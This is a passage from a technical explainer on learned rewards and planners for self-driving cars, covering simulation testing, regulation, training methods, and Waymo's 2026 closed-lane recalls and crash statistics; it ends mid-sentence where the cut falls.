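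Its early slowing raises the harder question of how much a careful driver should slow down when, for example, a child might run out from behind a parked van. The answer depends on how the driver weighs delay against a small risk. Engineers hoped to learn this kind of trade-off from demonstrations, but recordings of ordinary drivers can't settle what a careful driver should do. Waymo has an interest in the answer because it builds both the car and the benchmark, but it has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check how much the verdicts change when they vary the assumptions.

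### When the traffic learns from the same recordings

Simulated drivers and the recovered reward are often learned from the same kind of data, and sometimes from the same dataset, so errors in one can hide errors in the other. For example, a reward fitted to commuters who keep one-second gaps may penalize short gaps too little. If the car in front never stops suddenly in those recordings, simulated drivers trained on them almost never do so either. The automated car then tailgates for a million simulated miles without a crash, and the engineers conclude that the reward is safe.

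Using separate recordings for the planner and the traffic helps only if the second set contains what the first lacks. If the first has no sudden stops, another month of recordings from the same road probably has none either. Adversarial training doesn't necessarily help. In CARS, for example, the attacker can depart from recorded traffic, but its search starts from a model of that traffic, and so from what drivers usually do.

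Crash records are a better source of outside evidence. The vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission analysis of a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. The score is the probability that a random crash ranks as riskier on that measure than a random piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Engineers could use such records to check whether simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes at a realistic rate, and whether the recovered reward penalises the short gaps that precede crashes.

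Engineers can also script behaviour by hand, such as a lead car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, even if no recorded driver braked that hard. This ensures that the planner is tested on a sudden stop, but engineers still have to estimate how often such stops occur. Road tests remain necessary because even Motional's full-stack simulator showed much smaller differences between the company's planners than road tests in Las Vegas did.

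### What regulators require

The United Nations' vehicle-standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, and its virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

There are two sets of rules, with different legal status. UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicle approval, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had predicted a wait of one month.

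The other set, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each participating country has to take it through its own national process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting public comments until July 2027.

Regulation No. 185 sets no required number of simulated miles. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions requiring manufacturers to explain how they chose their scenarios and what measures and targets they used for coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions the car will face. Assessors then judge whether simulation, track tests and road tests together support the safety claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in stressing these provisions. The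 definition of coverage matters a great deal when testing a recovered reward, because a test set could include every road type and weather condition and still have no van approaching quickly from behind.

The European Union's own rule, published on EUR-Lex, is more explicit about simulators. The original 2022 text requires manufacturers to compare a simulator with real-world data, document its limits and estimate the uncertainty of its results. If that uncertainty is large enough to matter, they must add safety margins. The approval authority may run its own physical tests. The rule also requires cut-in tests with both avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

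The EU rule defines closed-loop testing more strictly than most researchers do, because it requires simulated objects to respond to the car. Testing against recorded traffic counts as open loop, so the log-replay results that researchers report as closed-loop would not qualify. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the EU amended the rule in March 2026, adding provisions for automated valet parking and removing a limit on how many such vehicles manufacturers could have approved.

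Work on the UN rules continues. In autumn 2026 documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment. Japan proposes considering specific provisions for systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash. The same problem arises with a policy trained on a recovered reward if the company can't tell whether the reward or the policy caused the crash.

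## Training that corrects the reward or the policy

Once engineers have traced a crash to the reward or the policy, they can retrain that part, but doing so does not fix the other. A policy trained to recover from short gaps will still tailgate if its reward favours them, and correcting the reward does not by itself train the policy to drive 12 metres behind another car.

### Corrections and takeovers

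When a person corrects a robot, the correction is evidence that the robot's reward is wrong. In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues used this evidence with a robot arm that people could push while it moved. Their algorithm compares the pushed trajectory with the planned one and shifts the reward weights w accordingly:

new w = w + α × (φ(corrected) − φ(planned))

Here φ gives a trajectory's feature totals, and α sets the size of the update. People spent less time and effort correcting this arm than one that did not learn from their pushes.

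A takeover on the road could work the same way. Suppose a reward has two features. One is the delay in seconds, with a weight of −1. The other is the number of metres by which the smallest gap falls short of 20 metres, with a weight of −0.1. The car plans to let the gap shrink to 8 metres, but the safety driver takes over and keeps it at 18.

| Trajectory | Delay | Shortfall | Score before | Score after |
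|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's plan | 0 s | 12 m | −1.20 | −2.40 |
| Driver's correction | 2 s | 2 m | −2.20 | −2.36 |

With α = 0.01, the update changes the weights to −0.98 and −0.2, which is just enough to make the driver's trajectory score higher.

The update to the reward weights goes wrong if the driver acted on something the features leave out. If a driver cancels a lane change because a fast van is approaching from behind, and the reward has no feature for traffic behind, the algorithm can only lower the reward for something else, such as changing lanes at all. Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to make the update smaller when no set of weights explains the correction well. This reduces the error, but someone still has to add the missing feature.

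Late takeovers are also misleading because a driver who notices the danger late has to brake hard, and the algorithm may infer that the driver prefers hard braking. There are few takeovers to learn from, and TreeIRL had just 15 for safety reasons in 268.4 miles of driving in Las Vegas.

### Learning from failures

Careful drivers rarely crash, so their recordings barely constrain the crash penalty. Shiarlis and colleagues suggested in 2016 that IRL should also use failed demonstrations. Their method searches for a reward under which the learner's feature totals resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Labeling the failures requires care, because a drive that ends in a crash may have been exemplary until its last two seconds.

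In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced the failures in simulation. They ran half-trained policies until something went wrong, and ran an expert policy with scripted mistakes, such as braking too late. At every step, they also recorded the action the expert policy would have taken. The resulting 22 million steps include 30,566 collisions. They used these data to train a world model to predict the consequences of a sequence of actions, and a separate risk estimator to predict the probability of a collision within 1.6 seconds. The planner picks actions by predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted risk.

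On 76 routes in the CARLA simulator, adding the risk penalty raised the driving score from 0.62 to 0.70. This score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres.

Drivers often brake hard just before a collision, so a risk estimate trained on crash data may wrongly associate braking with danger. SAFER's training therefore adds a penalty whenever the estimated risk is higher for a harder-braking version of the same actions. This rule is usually sensible, but braking harder can increase the risk when another vehicle is close behind. Qu and colleagues left the rule out of the later training in a second simulator, where replayed cars could run into a car that slowed down.

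The risk estimate worked much better on other drivers' crashes than on those of its own planner. One second before the recorded collisions in its training data, it gave a probability above one half in at least 95% of cases. The final planner had 68 collisions while moving during its evaluation, and the estimate exceeded one half before only about one in 20 of them. Some gap is unavoidable, since the planner steers away from the crashes it predicts and the remaining crashes are those it doesn't. Optimisation adds to the problem because, if 135 candidate plans all have random errors in their predicted scores, the plan with the highest score probably has an error in its favour.

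The staged data may matter more than the rest of the method. DreamerV3, an existing algorithm, learned from the same recordings without the expert's labels and scored 0.82. The final version of SAFER scored 0.80, which is not significantly different.

### Inferring what drivers never do

Some driving rules are closer to prohibitions than to preferences. Scobee and Sastry showed in 2020 how to infer them, starting from a reward the engineer already trusts. The algorithm computes how likely each trajectory would be under that reward, then looks for the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out anything a demonstrator did. It adds that prohibition and repeats until the improvement is small.

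In the earlier motorway example, passing, following and braking hard had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If ten drivers in a row follow on one stretch of road, their behaviour is more than 50,000 times as likely if passing is banned there than if there were no ban. A ban on hard braking makes it only about 2.6 times as likely, because there was already about a 39% chance that none of the ten would brake hard.

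A prohibition makes the penalty for an action infinite, which avoids having to choose between 8 points and 800. This is useful for preventing the car from driving off a bridge. It is harmful if the method infers a ban on leaving the lane from drivers who stayed in lane only because lorries boxed them in, or if the car later has to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van. The method also needs recordings in which drivers had a reason to take the forbidden action, so dry-road recordings can't reveal a ban on late braking in the rain.

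### Practising recoveries

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of closed-loop training, distinguishes methods that perturb demonstrations from those that let the policy drive. ChauffeurNet, a planner Waymo researchers introduced in 2018, belongs to the first group. The researchers moved the car away from its recorded position and drew a smooth path back, so the policy could train on recoveries that no human had driven. DriveIRL's random starting offsets serve the same purpose.

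According to Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, a drawback of random offsets is that they don't depend on the policy. They probably cover many states the car would never reach and too few of those it would. If the policy's fault is a small speed bias that it adds with every plan, sideways shifts train it to correct a different error.

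DAgger collects data in the right states, but it requires a person to provide steering and braking inputs while the policy has control. Kelly and colleagues made this more natural in 2019 with HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger). The person watches, takes over when the car seems to be in trouble, drives until it is safe, and hands control back. HG-DAgger adds only the driving after a takeover to the training data. The researchers tried it in simulation and on a test vehicle.

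Data from a driver's takeover begin where the driver reacted, which may be some time after the policy's mistake. If the car is closing on an obstacle at 5 metres per second and brakes too gently at 12 metres, a driver who needs a second to react takes over at about 7 metres. The policy learns to brake hard at 7 metres but still has no example of braking properly at 12.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses an automated expert in CARLA instead of a person, and checks by simulation whether a situation is still recoverable before the expert steps in. The check assumes that other road users won't react over the next few moments, so it can be wrong when they change what they are doing.

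### Staying close to a recording

A company with millions of recordings but no expert available can use the recordings as a guide. But a policy driving freely may leave the recorded path for good reasons. If the human turned left at a junction and the policy goes straight, training it to return to the human's path would teach it the wrong behavior.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), keeps the policy near the recording:

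1. The policy lists its K most likely actions.
2. The simulator carries out whichever of them ends nearest to the human's next position.
3. The training target is the action, from the policy's full list of possible actions, that would bring the car closest to the recording from wherever it now is.
4. The policy learns these targets by ordinary supervised learning, and the process repeats.

With K = 1, the policy drives on its own. If K covers every possible action, the car follows the human as closely as it can, and the method becomes plain behaviour cloning. Values in between let the policy make its own small errors but keep it from taking the wrong exit. In a planning test for the automated car, this training cut collisions by 25.7% and driving off the road by 33.9%.

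CAT-K needs a fixed list of actions and an exact way to calculate which one leads back to the human's path. Planners that work from camera images often have neither. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops the corrective target. It samples several complete plans from the policy, carries out the one closest to the human's drive, and treats the resulting drive as a new demonstration. If every plan is too far off, it blends the closest one with the human's path. In a simulator built from reconstructions of real scenes, RoaD raised a camera-based planner's driving score by 41% and reduced collisions by 54% in scenarios the planner had not trained on.

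Generating these drives takes a lot of computation, so Garcia-Cobo and colleagues also tested how often they need to be regenerated, using a model that simulates road users. Fine-tuning raised the model's realism score from 0.7653 to 0.7673 with constantly regenerated drives and to 0.7664 with drives collected once. They call the difference marginal, although it is nearly half of the improvement achieved with constantly regenerated drives.

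Both methods depend on the recorded driving being good. If the recorded drivers braked too late for a queue, the policy learns to return to late braking. *OPTED* (2026) reports that the recovery targets in its own version of RoaD were often poor or unsafe. OPTED instead lets the policy drive freely and takes the targets from an automated teacher that needs no camera images. At the same training budget, this worked better, raising one planner's score from 26.5% to 41.8% and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) raises a similar concern that some of the situations a policy gets itself into provide noisy training signals.

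Supervised targets can also reintroduce a hand-written reward. *Lao Siji* retrains openpilot, a driver-assistance system, on situations from its own simulated drives. In closed loop, the original model's plans gradually slowed to a stop. The new targets therefore restore the speed of the human or the surrounding traffic when there is nothing to yield to, which required an engineer to decide what counts as something to yield to.

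### Adding a reward for rare danger

If the recordings contain few examples of danger, none of these methods provides many. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their policy learned simultaneously from more than 100,000 miles of city driving and from a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but the combination reduced failures by over 38% in the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues see a weakness in this line of work too, because it is hard to write a reward that makes driving more realistic.

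In *DriveAnchor*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a planner they have also run on city streets. After initial imitation training, the algorithm nudges each planned trajectory towards similar recorded ones and checks whether this delays or prevents a collision. The planner learns to move its output in the directions that helped, while imitation training continues. On 10,000 unseen scenes, the share of candidate trajectories that hit something stationary within the shorter of two time horizons fell from 27.22% to 2.94%. The best candidates also came closer to the human's path. But the reward covers only fixed obstacles and road edges, so the planner learned nothing from it about braking cars. Both results are for candidate trajectories before the final safety checks, not trajectories the car drove.

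### Training against an attacker

Training can also generate dangerous situations. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), alternates between training a driving policy and training an attacker. The attacker generates several possible movements for another vehicle, estimates the total reward J that the policy would receive against each, and selects one with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ).

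Suppose three movements would leave the policy with 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 points. With τ = 0.1, the attacker picks the most damaging movement (0.7) 84% of the time, the 0.9 movement 11% and the 1.0 movement 4%. With τ = 5, it picks each about a third of the time. In the experiments, very low values of τ made the attacks too hard for the policy early in training, and high values gave it little to learn from. The attacker is also trained on its own comparisons, so it becomes more likely to generate the movements that currently hurt the policy most.

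The researchers tested policies from six reinforcement learning algorithms in replayed traffic and against four kinds of attacker. Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0% of drives on average, compared with 27.9% for those trained with an older attacker called CAT (unrelated to CAT-K) and 32.0% for those trained on replayed traffic alone. Training against attackers also helped in ordinary replayed traffic, where ADV-0's policies crashed in 15.9% of drives and those trained on replay in 20.9%. ADV-0 also cut the crash rate of PlanTF, a planner that had learned by imitation, from 35.7% to 26.3%.

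A theorem links performance against the attacker to performance in real traffic, but it guarantees very little in practice. The possible loss is

γ × √2 × Vmax × √KL / (1 − γ)

where Vmax is the largest possible value and KL is the average divergence between the attacker's behaviour and ordinary traffic. With γ = 0.99, this is 140 × Vmax × √KL. If totals lie between −Vmax and Vmax, the guarantee says nothing unless KL is below about 0.0002, and an attacker that close to ordinary traffic would hardly be an attacker.

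Adversarial training doesn't correct faults in the reward, because the attacker is trained to lower the same reward that the policy is trained to raise. This finds more kinds of failure than searching for collisions alone, since the attacker also learns to make the car stall or leave the road. But if the reward ignores how hard the car makes others brake, the attacker isn't trained to expose this behavior and the policy isn't trained to avoid it. Adversarial training can therefore make a policy very good at a misspecified reward. HA-RL adds at least one check from outside the reward by comparing the car's changes of speed with a human range.

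### Adapting to new places

SAFER tests what to update when a car meets situations missing from its data. After offline training, the planner drove for another million steps, or 27.8 hours, and the models learned from the results. One version updated only its predictions of what happens next, while the full version also updated its estimates of reward and risk.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
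|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Predictions of motion only | 0.719 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Reward and risk as well | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more staged pedestrian encounters, then adapted | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Updating only the motion predictions did not significantly raise the driving score, but updating all three raised it by 0.066 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.119). A planner may predict exactly where a pedestrian will be and still choose badly if it underestimates the risk. The method in the last row reduced collisions again, but the car got stuck in 11.0% of drives instead of 6.6%, so the further rise in driving score was not significant.

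Adaptation raised scores in the four towns that had supplied the original data, where all the extra driving took place, but not in the two towns where the system had never driven. Scores also rose on ten unused routes in one of the four towns, though ten routes are too few to be sure. A company should therefore expect to adapt the system separately in each city, with the risk of mistakes that this involves.

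A reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning would also be harder to update than the one Qu and colleagues used. In CARLA the true reward is a formula, and the simulator reports its value at every step, so SAFER only has to correct its estimate of a known quantity. A car with a recovered reward could observe what happened in a new city, but not how its passengers or other drivers valued it. It could still use collisions to update a risk estimate, if there were enough of them.

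### Leaving the planner alone

Engineers can also correct a planner's output without retraining anything. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, CLRE. It starts from the planner's trajectory and improves it under a hand-written objective that rewards progress and penalises closeness to other vehicles and road edges. CLRE uses several starting guesses, including braking and steering to one side, to produce several candidate trajectories. It discards any that would come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position and follows the best of the rest. If none is left, it follows the centre of the route. A forward radar limits the vehicle's speed whichever path it follows.

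On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, CLRE cut collision events from 117 to 97 with VAD, an imitation-based planner. The corrected car also drove further, completing an average of 71.5% of each route instead of 55.7%, so collisions per kilometre fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62.

In an ablation on 36 routes, the car's driving depended heavily on the written objective. Removing the progress term reduced collisions from 10 to 2, but it also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15, partly because the car stood still more. Removing the check on predicted positions increased collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance.

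CLRE uses the planner's predictions of other road users, so wrong predictions can make a dangerous candidate look safe. Hu and colleagues use only the most likely prediction for each road user. When they also required clearance from less likely ones, the share of moments with no acceptable candidate rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. The method is also currently too slow for a real car. The planner and correction together take about 230 milliseconds, but commands are due every 50 milliseconds, so the simulator waits for them.

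Unlike retraining, this approach does not correct the planner's faults, so the planner produces the same bad plans again in every similar scene. The advantage is that an engineer can read every term of the correction.

### Driving without demonstrations

Engineers who write rewards to correct what they learned from human demonstrations could instead write the whole reward and skip the demonstrations. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way in a simulator called Gigaflow, where copies of the same policy drive all the cars. After 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play, it beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without training on any human driving data. It averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, and the researchers also judged its driving realistic when they compared it with that of humans.

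*TerraZero* (2026) reports a self-play policy that scores higher on one of nuPlan's standard test sets than both Gigaflow, which scored 93.8, and the planners designed for nuPlan. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) transfers the skills of such a policy to a planner that works from camera images. Self-play directly addresses policy-induced shift and compounding error, because the policy constantly encounters its own mistakes during training and learns their consequences.

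*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, reports the highest scores relative to human driving. It first trains a teacher policy by reinforcement learning in nuPlan scenes. A serious safety failure ends the drive with a penalty, reaching a goal earns a bonus, and each step earns up to 1/110 of a point. The step reward is the product of six scores for safety, rule-following and comfort, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A camera-based planner then learns to copy the teacher's trajectories instead of a human's.

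The teacher scored 95.2 in log replay on a standard set of nuPlan scenes, where recorded human driving scored 93.5. With reactive traffic, the teacher scored 94.3 and the recorded driving 80.3. This larger gap is weak evidence of better driving, because nuPlan's rule-based cars often fail to make room for a replayed human. On NAVSIM's open-loop test, the camera-based planner scored 94.8, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 when trained on extra simulated scenes.

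The method still uses some human driving data. During training, the teacher's goals are places the recorded driver reached a few moments later. These goals show where people choose to be, but not how they got there.

### What the written rewards lose

*ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner trained only on a benchmark score with the same planner trained to imitate people. The planner chooses among 16,384 fixed trajectories. Training on the score alone gave worse "extended comfort", which measures how well successive plans agree, since a car that keeps changing its plan drives jerkily.

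| What the planner learned from | Overall score | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectories | 86.2 | 88.5 | 80.5 |
| The single highest-scoring trajectory | 76.7 | 88.3 | 18.5 |
| Scores of all trajectories | 84.2 | 89.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing plans | 85.3 | 84.1 | 77.2 |

The planner trained on scores alone made slightly more progress than the imitator but was much less consistent. Li and colleagues then added a comfort penalty, which restored most of the lost comfort but reduced progress by five points. The imitator had learned a reasonable balance between comfort and progress from recordings of human driving, without anyone specifying it.

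DriveZero's teacher did even worse on this comfort measure in the two stages of a harder test, scoring 18.2 and 10.9. The camera-based planner that copied it scored 51.6 and 41.3. Using demonstrations does not guarantee comfort either, since one planner that used them scored 28.4 and 43.2. The most comfortable planner in the comparison learned by imitation, but its overall score was 25.1, compared with 51.5 for DriveZero.

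Gigaflow's result on human-likeness was favourable, but Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that methods with hand-written rewards were not competitive on the main benchmark for realistic simulated traffic. Realism matters less for the automated car itself, because passengers may not want it to drive like a person. The car still has to be predictable to the people around it, and a policy trained only with copies of itself may drive as if those people will react the way it would.

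In their second simulator, Qu and colleagues compared a recovered reward directly with written ones. AIRL completed 54.8% of the road on average and crashed in 20.1% of drives. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a written reward, completed 72.9% and crashed in 18.9%. When they added an attacking vehicle, AIRL crashed in 27.8% of drives and TD3 in 39.7%, but AIRL also covered about a quarter less distance, so their crash rates per kilometre were about equal. These results give little reason to prefer AIRL.

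In Motional's road test, adding a recovered reward to a search guided by a hand-written reward more than doubled the distance between safety takeovers, which is a reason not to abandon recovered rewards entirely. No planner trained without demonstrations has a published road test comparing its performance with and without a reward learned from people.

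## What deployed fleets show, and what they leave unexplained

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a million times as far as TreeIRL drove in Las Vegas. A fleet that size meets situations too rare to come up in any road trial. But its record is evidence about recovered rewards only if the cars rely on a recovered reward, and Waymo's descriptions of its training do not mention one.

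### What operators disclose about training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems built on one large AI model. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic evaluates the driving. The Driver trains by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. The Critic also searches the fleet's recordings for poor driving, and Waymo generates better behaviour for those moments as new training data.

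On the road, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the Driver generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that the Critic checks for rough turns and uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe or illegal driving.

Neither article explains where the Critic's standards come from. Waymo may have trained it on people's ratings, which would make it a reward model trained on scores, or inferred the standards from good human driving, which would make it closer to a reward recovered by inverse reinforcement learning. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more miles of its own cars' driving, so human demonstrations probably matter less than before.

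Waymo says it uses a Critic to avoid relying on the Driver to evaluate its own performance. This is a good reason, but all three systems share an underlying model and may share its mistakes. If the model misses a certain arrangement of cones, the Driver may enter a closed lane and the Critic may not flag it. The validation layer could miss it too, because Waymo describes validation as using the objects and road features that the same model outputs.

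Other companies have published more about individual planners. Motional described its recovered reward in detail, Xiaomi trained DriveZero's teacher on a written reward, and Toyota researchers measured the harm from training on whole-plan scores. These are research papers, though, and a company may use something different in the cars it sells or operates.

### Thirteen entries and a software update

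The best-documented failure of Waymo's fleet began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane by driving between the cones that marked it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

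These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which Waymo reported the defect. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those capable of driverless freeway driving. NHTSA's version of the original 17 June filing described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

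The update changed several things at once. It improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and how remote staff can help a car that has entered one.

### California's bar and the second recall

Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes in the autumn, eight of them between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more entered a coned-off closure on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

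On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected service areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

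Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes.

The June update may have made entries much less likely per mile or per closure, even though their number fell only slightly. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles or passed many more closures in the autumn. The June filing gives no freeway mileage, so there is no baseline for comparing rates.

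### Recognition, map, rule or objective?

The June filing attributes the Bay Area entries to putting too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first cause would mean that part of the car's objective was wrong, whether Waymo wrote it or the car learned it, but the second could occur even with a perfect objective.

An invented example shows why the driving alone can't settle this. A lorry straddles the line ahead, so staying in the open lane carries a penalty of 2 points. The planner estimates the probability that the neighbouring lane is closed, multiplies it by the penalty for entering a closed lane, and enters that lane if the result is below 2.

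| Fault | Estimated probability of closure | Penalty for a closed lane | Expected penalty | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | Stays |
| Misses most of the cones | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | Enters |
| Trusts an outdated map | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | Enters |
| Objective tolerates closed lanes | 0.95 | 2 | 1.9 | Enters |
| Rule forbids passing the lorry | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | Enters, because the rule leaves no other option |

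In the third row, the car detects the cones correctly. Suppose the cones multiply the odds of a closure by 20. If the planner starts from even odds, the probability of a closure rises to 0.95. If the map shows an open lane and the planner starts from odds of 1 to 180, the same cones raise the probability only to 0.10. Waymo treats its maps as one input alongside the sensors, but it has not published how much weight the maps get.

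Two smaller faults can also combine. With a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 3, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is below 2, so the car enters. Correcting either number would have kept it out, since 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and 0.5 × 10 = 5 are both above 2. The error then has no single cause, and "and/or" would describe it accurately.

The two groups of entries may also have different causes. For Phoenix, the filing gives only one cause, that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Those closures were planned, so better map data might have prevented the entries even if the cameras missed the signs. For the Bay Area, where the cars passed between cones, it also lists a problem with the cars' priorities. The June update addressed both recognition and priorities, so even if it had prevented all further entries, it would not have shown which problem had caused the earlier ones.

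### Two recalls with clearer explanations

Waymo explained an earlier fault more fully. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release that August, which changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend. The software already had a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses. After the release, it sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

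According to the filing, the system ranked getting out of the way above waiting for the bus, and this caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Someone who had seen only the driving might instead have blamed a reward that put too little weight on the law. Waymo changed that ranking so that getting out of the way no longer comes first. A fault in the objective can therefore stay hidden until an engineer improves or replaces another part of the system.

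Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

In the other case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this failure to stop after detection as the defect. The car did detect the water, but the cause could still be a poor estimate of the depth, a missing rule, a reward that undervalues stopping, or a policy that never learned to stop. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars away from fast roads at times of high flood risk. Like leaving the freeways, this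 works whatever the cause, so it is a sensible first response but does not help identify the cause.

### How the average can be good

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
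|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury benchmark is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

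The two analyses disagree about individual cities. The institute found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), while Waymo reports reductions in injury crashes of 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The analyses cover different mileages and probably different kinds of crash. The choice of human benchmark also has a large effect, since Waymo's own injury rate is similar in the two cities, at 0.56 and 0.67, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall advantage looks solid, but its size in any one city is much less certain.

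The closed-lane entries don't conflict with any of this. A car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone isn't counted in injury crashes, however close it came to a worker. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, and the data end in June, before the autumn entries.

Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. If all 13 spring entries had injured someone, adding them would raise Waymo's total to 195, and the reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

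An average failure rate also doesn't show how closely a fleet's failures are related. Thirteen entries in 271.3 million miles is one every 21 million miles, but seven of them happened on one day in one area, because every car there ran similar software and could make the same mistake at the same closure. One human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't cause other drivers to misread it. The rule of three and similar calculations assume independent failures, so they can make a fleet look safer than it is in an unusual setting.

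The crash record is weak evidence about the reward. An automated car is never drunk or looking at a phone, and it has sensors on all sides, so it could crash far less often than people do even with a mediocre reward. Waymo's advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, the type most closely related to following distance and braking, with 88 injury crashes against a benchmark of 169. But that count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so it doesn't show that the cars follow too closely.

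### What outsiders would need to blame the reward

For a single entry, investigators would need the sensor recording, the map, the software's estimate that the lane was closed, the trajectories it considered and their scores, and the output of the validation layer. They could then rerun the decision and change one thing at a time:

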